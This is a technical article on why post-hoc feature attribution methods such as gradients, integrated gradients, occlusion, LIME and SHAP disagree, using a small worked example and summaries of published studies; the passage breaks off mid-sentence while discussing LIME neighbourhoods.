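# Disagreement between post-hoc explanation methods, and whether reducing bias can resolve it

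## What post-hoc explanation methods compute

A post-hoc explanation is an account of how a machine-learning model behaves, computed after training without changing the model. The most common kind is the feature attribution, a list of scores for how much each part of the input influenced a particular prediction. Feature attribution methods such as LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients often give conflicting scores for the same prediction by the same model. Whether reducing bias, in any of the word's several senses, could remove the conflict depends first on what the methods calculate.

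### Models, features and attributions

Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of numbers x and returns a number, such as the probability that a patient has the flu or an image classifier's score for the class "dog". Each entry in the list is a feature, such as a body temperature, the brightness of one pixel, or a 1 or 0 indicating whether a word occurs in an email. Training adjusts the constants in the function until its outputs fit a collection of examples, and the constants are then fixed. Anyone with access to the model can compute f(x) for any input, but a large neural network has so many constants that a person learns very little from reading them.

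*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines a feature attribution as a vector with one number per feature, which divides the credit or blame for a single prediction among the features. A positive score means the feature pushed the output up, and a negative score means it pushed the output down. Models that are simple enough for people to reason about directly hardly need such scores. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) calls these models intrinsically interpretable and distinguishes them from post-hoc methods, which take a trained model of any complexity and construct an explanation from its properties.

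People want such explanations partly to decide whether to act on a prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a doctor whose software predicts flu. If the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, the doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu. Explanations also help people find faults in a classifier. Ribeiro et al. trained one to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out posts. The explanation for one post gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no bearing on either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same flawed collection, so the accuracy figure did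 not reveal the problem.

For seeing what the methods do, a far smaller model is better:

f(x) = 3·x1 + x2·x3 + 0.5·x3, at the input x = (1, 4, 1).

The output is 3 + 4 + 0.5 = 7.5. The terms 3·x1 and 0.5·x3 each depend on one feature. The product x2·x3 is an interaction, a part of the output that depends on several features jointly and cannot be written as a sum of single-feature effects. Raising x2 from 0 to 4 adds 4 to the output when x3 is 1 and nothing when x3 is 0. So x2 has no single effect, but a feature attribution must still assign it one number.

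A perturbation is a changed copy of the input, which an explanation method feeds to the model to see how the output responds. A baseline is the reference input, or reference distribution, against which a method measures a feature's contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies the baseline by the way people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. A model usually cannot run with a feature missing, so some value has to stand for its absence. For images, the paper uses a black image. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, including the average of the data, a sample from the training set and a blurred copy of the image. In the worked example, the baseline is (0, 0, 0), where f is 0, so the difference to be explained is the full 7.5.

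### Scores from the gradient

The gradient is the list of a function's partial derivatives. Each one is the rate at which the output changes when one feature moves by a tiny amount and the others stay still:

score of feature i = ∂f/∂xᵢ, taken at the input x.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to explain image classifiers. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the gradient of the class score gives that function's weights. Simonyan et al. plotted the absolute values of these weights as a "saliency map", which is brightest where a small change in a pixel would alter the class score most.

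In the worked example, the derivative is 3 with respect to x1, x3 = 1 with respect to x2, and x2 + 0.5 = 4.5 with respect to x3, so the gradient scores are (3, 1, 4.5). If x3 increases from 1 to 1.01, the output rises by 0.045.

A gradient gives the rate at which a model's output changes with each input, which can differ greatly from the amount that input contributes to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model of someone's capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so another dollar would add more if invested in x2. But if the investor has put $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2, x1 accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and x2 for only $10,000. The paper calls the rates a local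 attribution and the amounts a global one, and treats them as answers to separate questions.

Multiplying each rate by the feature's value turns it into an amount:

score of feature i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Gradient times input multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe it as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were zero. For the example it gives 1·3, 4·1 and 1·4.5, or (3, 4, 4.5). Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a pixel with the value 0 always gets the score 0. If 0 encodes black, the map for a correctly classified black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. They also accept the argument for multiplying, which is that in a linear model a feature's weight times its value is its contribution to the total.

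Their own proposal addresses a different trouble. Gradient maps of images tend to look noisy, with bright pixels scattered in no evident pattern. Smilkov and his co-authors suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply over distances too small to matter. They moved from one image to a second that looked identical to a human, with the classifier correct all the way, and the derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly over that short path. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

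score of feature i = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ taken at x + εₖ,

where each εₖ is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Setting σ to 10–20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and beyond about 50 copies they found little further change. They judged clarity by eye, having no ground truth to compare against. On the worked example SmoothGrad adds nothing, because each derivative is a straight-line function of the features and the noise averages out to (3, 1, 4.5). A single run still wobbles: with σ = 0.5 and 50 copies, the scores for x2 and x3 would typically miss by about 0.07.

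Integrated gradients starts from a failure of the plain gradient. Take the one-feature function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(u) equals u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. Between the baseline x = 0 and the input x = 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it stops climbing at x = 1, so the gradient at the input is 0. The only feature there is gets no credit for a change that it alone produced. Sundararajan and his co-authors avoid the flat spot by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline b to the input, and then multiplying by the distance that the feature travelled:

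score of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ taken at b + α(x − b), dα.

In the worked example the line runs through the points (α, 4α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1.

- For x1 the derivative is 3 all along the line, and the score is 1·3 = 3.
- For x2 the derivative at each point is x3, here α, which averages ½. The score is 4·½ = 2.
- For x3 the derivative is x2 + 0.5, here 4α + 0.5, which averages 2.5. The score is 1·2.5 = 2.5.

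The scores (3, 2, 2.5) add up to 7.5, the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. This method's scores always add up to that difference, a property called completeness. On a real network the integral can't be solved by hand, so software approximates it with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and they advise users to check the scores' total against the difference in outputs. With 20 points the worked example gives (3, 2.1, 2.6), which adds up to 7.7. They also argued that a short list of desirable properties singles out the straight line among all possible paths, but this argument has not held up as first stated. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work produced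 counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they offer four new sets of properties in their place.

### Scores from removing features

Other methods change the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. They don't use derivatives, so they work on any model that someone can run.

Occlusion is the simplest. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered different portions of an image with a grey square and watched the classifier's output, in order to learn whether the classifier had located the object or was relying on its surroundings. The version for single features replaces one feature at a time with its baseline value:

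score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ).

In the worked example, setting x1 to 0 lowers the output from 7.5 to 4.5, a drop of 3. Setting x2 to 0 removes the product and leaves 3.5, a drop of 4. Setting x3 to 0 removes both the product and the 0.5 and leaves 3, a drop of 4.5. Occlusion therefore gives (3, 4, 4.5), the same as gradient times input. The two methods match here because the function is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed, but they do not generally match on other functions.

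LIME and Shapley values remove features in groups. With three features there are eight groups to keep, and the model's output for each, with zeros in the other places, is easy to list:

| Features kept | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| x1 | 3 |
| x2 | 0 |
| x3 | 0.5 |
| x1, x2 | 3 |
| x1, x3 | 3.5 |
| x2, x3 | 4.5 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 7.5 |

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a linear model to such outputs. It first redescribes the input as a row of switches: this word is present or absent, this patch of the image is visible or greyed out. It then generates perturbations by turning off random sets of switches, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the perturbations that lie closer to the original. Finally it looks for the simple model g that minimises

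Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/h²).

Here z is a perturbation, z′ is the same perturbation written as switches, D is a distance, h sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance, and Ω penalises complexity, in practice by limiting how many features g can use. The coefficients of g are the scores. Ribeiro et al. report that explaining a prediction from a random forest with 1,000 trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop with 5,000 perturbations, while explaining one from a large image network took about 10 minutes.

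LIME's scores for the worked example depend on the choice of h. Suppose the fit uses each of the table's eight rows once, includes an intercept but no complexity penalty, and sets D² to the number of features switched off. At h = 1, the scores are about (3, 2.92, 3.42). As h grows, the rows' weights become equal and the scores approach (3, 2, 2.5); as h shrinks, the scores approach (3, 4, 4.5). At h = 1, the fitted linear model also gives 7.21 instead of the actual prediction of 7.5. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) attribute such misses to LIME's designers choosing its weights by rule of thumb.

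Lundberg and Lee took their alternative from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Their earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), gives the most readable form of it. Put the features in some order and add them one by one to the baseline. Note how much the output changes when feature i joins. Then average that change over every possible order. The usual formula groups together the orders in which the same features come before i:

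φᵢ = Σ over all sets S without i of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where M is the number of features, |S| the number of features in S, and v(S) the model's output when it has only the features in S.

Three features can join in six orders. x1 adds 3 in every order. x2 adds 0 in the three orders where it joins before x3, because x3 is still zero and so their product is too. It adds 4 in the other three, for an average of 2. x3 adds 0.5 when it joins before x2 and 4.5 when it joins after, for an average of 2.5. The Shapley values are therefore (3, 2, 2.5), which also add up to 7.5.

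Computing v(S) requires choosing how to handle the features absent from S. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the model's expected output given the features that are present. Because that expectation is hard to compute, they allow approximating it by treating the features as independent or by replacing absent features with their average values. The worked example replaces them with zeros. Lundberg and Lee prove that, once this choice is fixed, only one additive attribution has all three of these properties: the scores account for the full prediction, a missing feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

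The trouble with the Shapley formula is its length. Each extra feature doubles the number of sets, so that 20 features already make more than a million. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced for this reason, recovers the same values from a LIME-style linear fit with no complexity penalty and with the weights

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)],

where s is the number of features switched on and C(M, s) the number of ways to choose s features out of M. For the empty set and the full set this weight is infinite, which forces the line to pass exactly through the baseline output and the prediction. For the remaining six rows of the table it comes to ⅓ each, and the fit returns (3, 2, 2.5). With every set in the fit KernelSHAP is exact, as *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) notes. With many features users can afford only a selection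 of the sets, and what they get is an estimate.

Shapley values and integrated gradients agree in the worked example, but they canFdiffer on other functions. One such function is min(x1, x2), evaluated at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x1, which is the smaller feature all along the line from the baseline to the input, while Shapley values give each feature ½. Sundararajan and his co-authors, who give this example, call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

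### The product term and the three rankings

The methods give different amounts for the worked example because of the product x2·x3, which is worth 4. Occlusion counts it twice, since removing either feature destroys the product and so each gets the full 4. The occlusion scores therefore add up to 11.5, which is 4 more than the output. Shapley values split the product in half, because the 4 goes to whichever of the two features is added later, and each is added later in half the orders. Integrated gradients reaches the same split by averaging gradients along the line. Shrikumar and her co-authors also split products this way in an early version of their DeepLIFT method, and called the rule a "viable" choice, which seems the right strength of claim.

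The scores differ even though both methods calculate them correctly. Removing x2 alone lowers the output by 4, which matches its occlusion score but not its Shapley value of 2. Removing x2 and x3 together lowers the output by 4.5, which matches the sum of their Shapley values but not the sum of their occlusion scores, 8.5. Ancona and colleagues compared several methods, including occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients, and proved that their scores match the effect of removing every possible set of features only if the model behaves linearly. This is because one number per feature cannot also record what two features do jointly.

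| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum | Ranking, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (and SmoothGrad, on average) | 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 8.5 | x3, x1, x2 |
| Gradient times input, occlusion | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 11.5 | x3, x2, x1 |
| Shapley values, integrated gradients | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | x1, x3, x2 |

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) reports that practitioners often meet such conflicts, and it fits all of these methods except exact Shapley values into a common framework. The methods disagree here even though the model has three features, its formula is known, and every entry in the table is exact. Depending on the method, the most important feature is x3 or x1, and x1 ranks first, second or last.

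## How disagreement is defined, and how often it occurs

Two explanation methods disagree when their explanations of the same prediction by the same model differ in the top features, the order of those features, or their signs. The three rankings in the worked example fit this definition because only the method changes between them.

Explanations can differ for other reasons, and a comparison that mixes these reasons together is hard to interpret. Methods that sample at random, such as SmoothGrad, return slightly different scores on every run, and taking more samples reduces this variation. Explanations also differ when the models differ, even if the models make similar predictions. Even without randomness, one method can give conflicting results when a user changes a setting. At h = 1, LIME gives x1 a score of 3 and x2 a score of 2.92. At h = 0.95, the score for x1 is still 3, but x2 rises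 to 3.01 and overtakes x1 for second place, behind x3. A published figure for the agreement between LIME and SHAP therefore holds only for particular settings of each.

### What practitioners count as disagreement

The definition by top features, order and sign comes from people who use the methods at work. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for half an hour each for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. The final version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, reports six predictive models instead of the eight in the 2022 preprint, and 25 participants instead of 24 in a separate user study.

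The interviewees worked for US technology and financial companies, and all used methods such as LIME, SHAP or gradients in their daily work. Sixteen had more than two years' experience with such tools. Twenty-two of the 25 almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often run into some form of disagreement. The 84% is a share of people, so it doesn't measure how many predictions produce a conflict, and it comes from a small group who routinely compare methods.

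Krishna and his co-authors also asked the interviewees what they would call a disagreement. For 21 of them, the set of top features, usually the first five to ten, mattered most. Nineteen looked at the signs, and one described two explanations that differed on whether a bankruptcy counted towards or against a loan denial. Eighteen looked at the order of the top features, and sixteen checked the relative order of particular features they cared about, such as whether salary outranked credit score.

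Twenty-four of the 25 (96%) believed that raw scores from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP divides up the model's output. This is clearly correct for some pairs of methods. In the worked example, the gradient's score of 4.5 for x3 is a rate and the Shapley value of 2.5 is an amount, so the difference between them is meaningless. But other pairs can be compared. Occlusion and Shapley values are both in units of the output, and their scores for x2 (4 and 2) differ by exactly the half of the product that Shapley values assign to x3.

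Ignoring the amounts also has a drawback, because a comparison by rank treats LIME's narrow gap between x1 and x2 (3 and 2.92) the same as the gradient's wide gap (3 and 1).

### Six measures of agreement

From the interviews Krishna and colleagues derived six measures, all of which take higher values when two explanations are more alike. Four of them look only at each explanation's top k features, which are the k features with the largest scores once the signs are dropped:

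- feature agreement = (features in both top-k sets) / k
- rank agreement = (features in both sets and at the same rank) / k
- sign agreement = (features in both sets and with the same sign) / k
- signed rank agreement = (features in both sets, at the same rank and with the same sign) / k

The remaining two apply to any set of n features that a user picks, which may be all of them. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i, and there are no ties, it equals

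1 − 6·Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)],

which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

In the worked example, the gradient ranks x3 first and x1 second, while Shapley values rank x1 first and x3 second. The top two features are the same, so feature agreement is 1, but neither feature has the same rank under both methods, so rank agreement is 0. Shapley values and occlusion share only x3 among their top two, at different ranks, so feature agreement is 0.5 and rank agreement is 0. Over all three features, the Shapley and occlusion ranks differ by 2 for x1 and by 1 each for x2 and x3. The squared differences add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5.

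| Measure | Gradient and Shapley values | Shapley values and occlusion | Gradient and occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, k = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature agreement, k = 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feature agreement, k = 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement, k = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rank agreement, k = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement, k = 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
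| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The gradient and occlusion agree perfectly on the top feature, while Shapley values rank a different feature first. If we look at the top two features and ignore their order, the gradient matches Shapley values instead. At k = 3, feature agreement is 1 for every pair because there are only three features.

All the scores in the example are positive, so sign agreement equals feature agreement. The two differ if x1 is changed from 1 to −1. The gradient for x1 is still 3, because raising x1 still raises the output, but its Shapley value becomes −3, because the output is 3 lower than it would be with x1 at 0. The top two features are the same as before, but sign agreement between the gradient and Shapley values falls from 1 to 0.5. The interviewee with the two bankruptcy explanations called opposite signs a clear disagreement and trusted the prediction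 under only one of the explanations. Here both signs are correct, because the two methods measure different things about x1.

Krishna and his co-authors called a disagreement non-trivial if it scored below 0.75 on an agreement measure or below 0.5 on rank correlation. By these thresholds, the gradient and Shapley values at k = 2 agree well enough in features, signs and rank correlation, but disagree in rank, signed rank and pairwise order.

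A fixed cutoff is also awkward because two random orderings agree to some extent by chance, and how much depends on the measure. With n features, random orderings have an average feature agreement of k/n, an average rank agreement of 1/n, an average pairwise rank agreement of ½ and an average rank correlation of 0. For seven features and k = 5, feature agreement averages 0.71 by chance, so a value of 0.7 is not evidence that two explanations agree. The value can't fall below 0.6, since any two sets of five out of seven features share at least three members.

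Rank agreement is strict partly because it counts only exact matches. In an appendix, Krishna and his co-authors try a more lenient measure, weighted rank agreement, which gives each shared feature partial credit of 1 − |difference in rank|/k and divides the total by k. For the gradient and Shapley values at k = 2, weighted rank agreement is 0.5, while rank agreement is 0. The weighted measure also gave higher agreement on real data.

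### Measurements on tables, text and images

Krishna and his co-authors applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, on four kinds of data.

| Data | What the model predicts | Models | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | whether a defendant's risk score is low or high | logistic regression, random forest, boosted trees, neural network | 7 |
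| German Credit | a borrower's credit risk | the same four types | 20 |
| AG_News | the subject of a news sentence | a recurrent neural network (LSTM) | words |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 images | one of 1,000 object classes | a convolutional network (ResNet-18) | pixels, or patches of pixels |

COMPAS is a commercial product that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The models here learn to reproduce its scores from facts such as age, race and number of prior crimes. The two tree-based models have no usable gradient, so only LIME and KernelSHAP could explain them.

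Before comparing the sampling methods, the team increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much. This took 2,000 samples on the tabular data and 500 perturbations for LIME and KernelSHAP on the text data. The differences they report are therefore mostly not due to random variation between runs, which more samples would remove.

On COMPAS, with the neural network and k = 5, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other four measures. These two measures also have the highest values under random ordering, 0.71 and 0.5, so the ranking of the measures carries little information. The rank correlations for individual defendants are more informative. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the correlation was negative for several defendants, meaning the two methods tended to rank features in opposite orders.

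Rank agreement fell as k grew. Chance cannot explain this, because random orderings have the same average rank agreement at every k. The methods matched more often on the first places than on the later ones, so a user who reads only the top of the list sees less disagreement about rank.

On both the logistic regression and the neural network, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Every pairing across those two groups disagreed more. The gradient and SmoothGrad return rates, while gradient times input and integrated gradients return amounts, and the two can differ even for a linear formula, as in Ancona and colleagues' investment example. Explanations can therefore disagree even when the model is simple, although complexity may add to the disagreement. On both COMPAS and German Credit, the neural network's explanations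 disagreed at least as much as the logistic regression's.

Disagreement also looked stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS. Krishna and his co-authors suggest this is because German Credit's 20 features can be ordered in more ways than COMPAS's 7. That explains at least part of the gap, since the rank agreement expected by chance drops from about 0.14 to 0.05. They later added two larger datasets, one on forest cover with 54 features and one on gas concentrations with 128, and compared all four by rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, whose chance levels don't depend on the number of features. They saw no drastic change from 7 features to 128, except that LIME and KernelSHAP correlated substantially less with the other methods on the 128-feature dataset.

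Agreement was far lower on text. With k = 11, about a quarter of an average sentence, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. Chance would give about 0.02 for a sentence of 44 words, so part of the drop from tables to text again comes from the lower level of chance agreement. Rank correlation doesn't have this problem, but it was also low, averaging 0.273 between LIME and the other methods and only 0.113 between KernelSHAP and the others. Gradient-based methods agreed more with each other. Feature agreement between the plain gradient and gradient times input was 0.61, compared with about 0.25 by chance.

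The highest and lowest agreement both occurred on images. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of pixels, agreed closely on every measure: 0.95 for features, 0.93 for pairwise order, 0.92 for signs, 0.90 for rank correlation, 0.85 for rank and 0.82 for signed rank. The gradient-based methods scored single pixels. The rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, and other pairs of these methods were not much higher.

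Krishna and his co-authors conclude that agreement could depend heavily on how finely the image is divided. That is plausible, but their design can't show it, because they compare LIME and KernelSHAP only on patches and the gradient-based methods only on pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP may agree because they are similar methods, both fitting a linear model to perturbations, and because the patches came from hand-drawn outlines of the objects, which leaves few patches to rank. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad may disagree because the first measures an amount and the second a rate, and they also disagreed on COMPAS, which is tabular data. Separating these causes would require adding up the pixel scores within each patch and comparing the gradient-based methods again on the totals.

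### Rank correlation and a sentence that looks the same

Neely and colleagues found much the same in language models a year before the preprint. *Order in the Court* (2021) compares LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP, one based on gradients and the other on DeepLIFT. It compares these methods with one another and with attention, the weights that set how much each word contributes to the next step of the calculation in some networks. The study used models of two designs and tasks involving either single texts or pairs of texts. In most cases, none of the methods agreed.

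Neely and colleagues questioned a way of testing whether attention works as an explanation. Earlier researchers had calculated the rank correlation between attention weights and another method's scores, and had taken a high value as support for attention and a low value as evidence against it. If the other methods don't correlate with each other either, a low value isn't evidence against attention in particular. Neely and colleagues concluded that rank correlation does not measure the quality of these methods.

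Rank correlation can also exaggerate how different two explanations are. A follow-up paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), shows heatmaps of word importance for one film-review sentence. The heatmaps look alike, and every method except integrated gradients marks the word "technically" as important. Yet the average Kendall correlation across the methods is 0.01. Kendall's coefficient is the share of word pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so the methods order a pair of words the same way only about half the time, as expected by chance.

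Two explanation methods can have a low Kendall rank correlation even when they agree completely on the most important words. Suppose that, in a 20-word sentence, both methods give high scores to the same two words, in the same order, and score the other 18 close to zero, in no particular order. The 20 words form 190 pairs. The methods agree on the order of all 37 pairs that include at least one of the two important words, and on about half of the other 153. Kendall's coefficient is therefore about 37/190, or 0.19, while feature agreement and rank agreement at k = 2 are both 1.

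A low correlation over every word in a sentence is weak evidence that two methods disagree about which words drove a prediction. The top-k measures on AG_News are better evidence because they leave out the many unimportant words, and they also showed low agreement for most pairs of methods. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) reports low agreement between LIME and other methods in text summarisation.

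### The same two methods on three tables

The same two methods can agree closely on one dataset and disagree on another. In 2026, Minyeong Kim compared SHAP, LIME and two kinds of plot on three standard tabular datasets: Heart Disease (270 patients), German Credit (1,000 borrowers) and Adult Census (48,842 people). The models were logistic regression and three types of tree ensemble. SHAP and LIME had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 on Heart Disease and −0.47 on Adult Census. The Adult Census figure is close to the correlation of −0.5 between Shapley values and occlusion in the worked example, where the feature that ranks first by one method ranks last by the other.

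Kim attributes the contrast to dataset size and number of features, since Heart Disease is small with few features and Adult Census is large with many. Three datasets are too few to separate these two effects from each other or from other differences between patient and census records. Krishna and colleagues compared methods on datasets with 7 to 128 features and found that agreement stayed fairly steady for most pairs, which is evidence against the number of features as a general cause. However, LIME agreed less with most other methods on the dataset with 128 features.

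Part of the contrast may come from instability in LIME's own rankings, which Kim found on data with many features. The standard deviation of a feature's rank was 40% of its mean, compared with less than 14% for SHAP. LIME's top-three lists had an overlap of 0.52, measured as shared features divided by all features in either list. Two lists that share two of their three features have an overlap of 0.5, so typically one of the top three changed. Rankings this unstable will correlate poorly with those of any other method. But instability alone would pull a correlation towards zero, not down to −0.47.

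SHAP agreed more consistently with partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output over a dataset changes as one feature takes each of its values in turn. The correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.90, and Kim recommends the two as a reliable pair for checking each other. A partial dependence plot describes the model as a whole, so it can't confirm SHAP's explanation of any one prediction.

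Kim also added an artificial feature to the Heart Disease data that had a 0.9 correlation with an existing feature, and the feature SHAP had ranked first fell to seventh. A model must be retrained before it can use a new feature, so the two rankings explain different models and don't show a disagreement between methods. The second model may have shifted much of its reliance to the added feature, in which case both SHAP rankings would be correct.

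### How people choose between conflicting explanations

In the last part of their work, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. The team chose examples in which the methods disagreed strongly. Each participant saw five of the 15 possible pairs of methods, with bar charts showing the scores for all seven COMPAS features. Participants were told to assume that the neural network had correctly predicted a high risk.

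When comparing explanations, participants answered "mostly disagree" in 50% of cases, "completely disagree" in 18%, "mostly agree" in 28% and "completely agree" in 4%. Their answers were consistent with the measurements. Everyone who compared the gradient with SmoothGrad saw at least some agreement, and everyone who compared it with integrated gradients saw at least some disagreement.

When participants were asked which explanation they would rely on, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was one of the two, and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. These percentages are imprecise because each pair received only about eight answers. In 33% of cases, participants cited the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Neither reason depends on the prediction being explained. Participants from companies cited theory more often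 than academics did (42% against 25%).

Another 32% of the reasons were that one explanation fit the participant's intuition better. Choosing this way is risky when the purpose is to find out whether a model behaves as it should. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data. If the network does rely on race, a person who prefers the explanation with sensible-looking features, such as prior crimes and length of stay in jail, will discard the one that points to the problem. The same choice would be right if the network doesn't rely on race, but the charts alone can't show whether it does.

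The study also asked about everyday practice. Of the 19 respondents who had used explanation methods, 14 had met disagreements at work, and three of the other five said they hadn't really paid attention. Seven of the 14 resolved disagreements by personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Another five had no way of resolving them, and several of these hoped researchers would supply one. Krishna and his co-authors combine these two groups, 12 people in all, into the paper's headline figure of 86%. The remaining two would use a quantitative test of faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation describes what the model does.

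In 38% of the cases where participants saw a conflict, they answered "it depends" instead of choosing between the explanations. Some wanted to see the feature values or ask a subject expert, and others would have combined the two explanations. One participant said the choice depended on the question, because one method compared the defendant with a baseline individual and the other described the model's behaviour close to the defendant's data.

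## Why the methods disagree even when each is computed exactly

A method's target is the set of scores it would return with exact calculation and unlimited samples. Estimation error is the gap between that target and the scores the method returns in practice, and it can make two methods disagree. More samples shrink this error, but they can't remove disagreement caused by different targets, as in the worked example. Most differences between targets come from which changed inputs a method uses and how it divides up an interaction.

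### Eight methods as one kind of fit

LIME's scores are the coefficients of a linear model that approximates f near the input. Han and colleagues show that the same description covers seven other methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion, KernelSHAP and C-LIME, a variant of LIME that adds continuous noise to the features instead of switching them off. Each method returns the coefficients of

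g* = the g in G with the smallest average loss ℓ(f, g, x, ξ), for ξ drawn from Z.

G is a class of simple models, and all eight methods use linear models. ξ is the random change that turns the input x into a perturbation, and it is drawn from the distribution Z, which Han and her co-authors call the neighbourhood. The loss ℓ penalises mismatches between f and g. Its average over the neighbourhood must be zero only when f and g give the same output on every perturbation there, although the outputs may differ by a constant if the loss compares gradients.

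The methods use two main kinds of loss. Squared error compares the outputs of f and g, as in LIME. Gradient matching compares their slopes:

ℓ = ‖∇f − ∇g‖², with both gradients taken with respect to ξ.

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, which is its list of coefficients. Gradient matching therefore finds the single list closest to the gradients of f in the neighbourhood, and in squared distance that is their average. If the perturbations add normal noise, this average is SmoothGrad by definition. If they shrink the whole input towards zero by a random fraction, the chain rule multiplies the average gradient along the line from zero to the input by xᵢ, which gives integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

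| Method | Perturbations | What the linear model matches | Scores in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | add normal noise, in the limit of no noise | gradients | (3, 1, 4.5) |
| SmoothGrad | add normal noise | gradients | (3, 1, 4.5) |
| C-LIME | add normal noise | outputs | (3, 1, 4.5) |
| Integrated gradients | multiply the input by a fraction between 0 and 1 | gradients | (3, 2, 2.5) |
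| Gradient times input | multiply the input by a fraction close to 1 | gradients | (3, 4, 4.5) |
| KernelSHAP | set random features to zero, with Shapley weights | outputs | (3, 2, 2.5) |
| LIME | set random features to zero, with more weight on small changes | outputs | depends on the width h |
| Occlusion | set one feature to zero | the drop in output | (3, 4, 4.5) |

Some methods fall outside the framework. DeepLIFT, for instance, can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, so its scores can't come from approximating the function alone.

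Han and her co-authors checked the correspondence on a network that predicts life expectancy from a country's health and economic data. They explained 100 predictions with standard software and again with the matching fits, and the two sets of scores were very similar. The methods also fell into two clusters with similar scores, one containing the gradient and SmoothGrad and the other containing LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input. Krishna and colleagues found a compatible split on COMPAS, where gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients but not with the plain gradient.

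### The same method in different neighbourhoods

The neighbourhood alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose that LIME keeps each feature of the worked example on with probability p, independently of the others, and otherwise sets it to the zero baseline. With zᵢ as the switch for feature i (1 for on, 0 for off), the model's output is

3·z1 + 4·z2·z3 + 0.5·z3.

A linear model can match everything here except the product, which splits into

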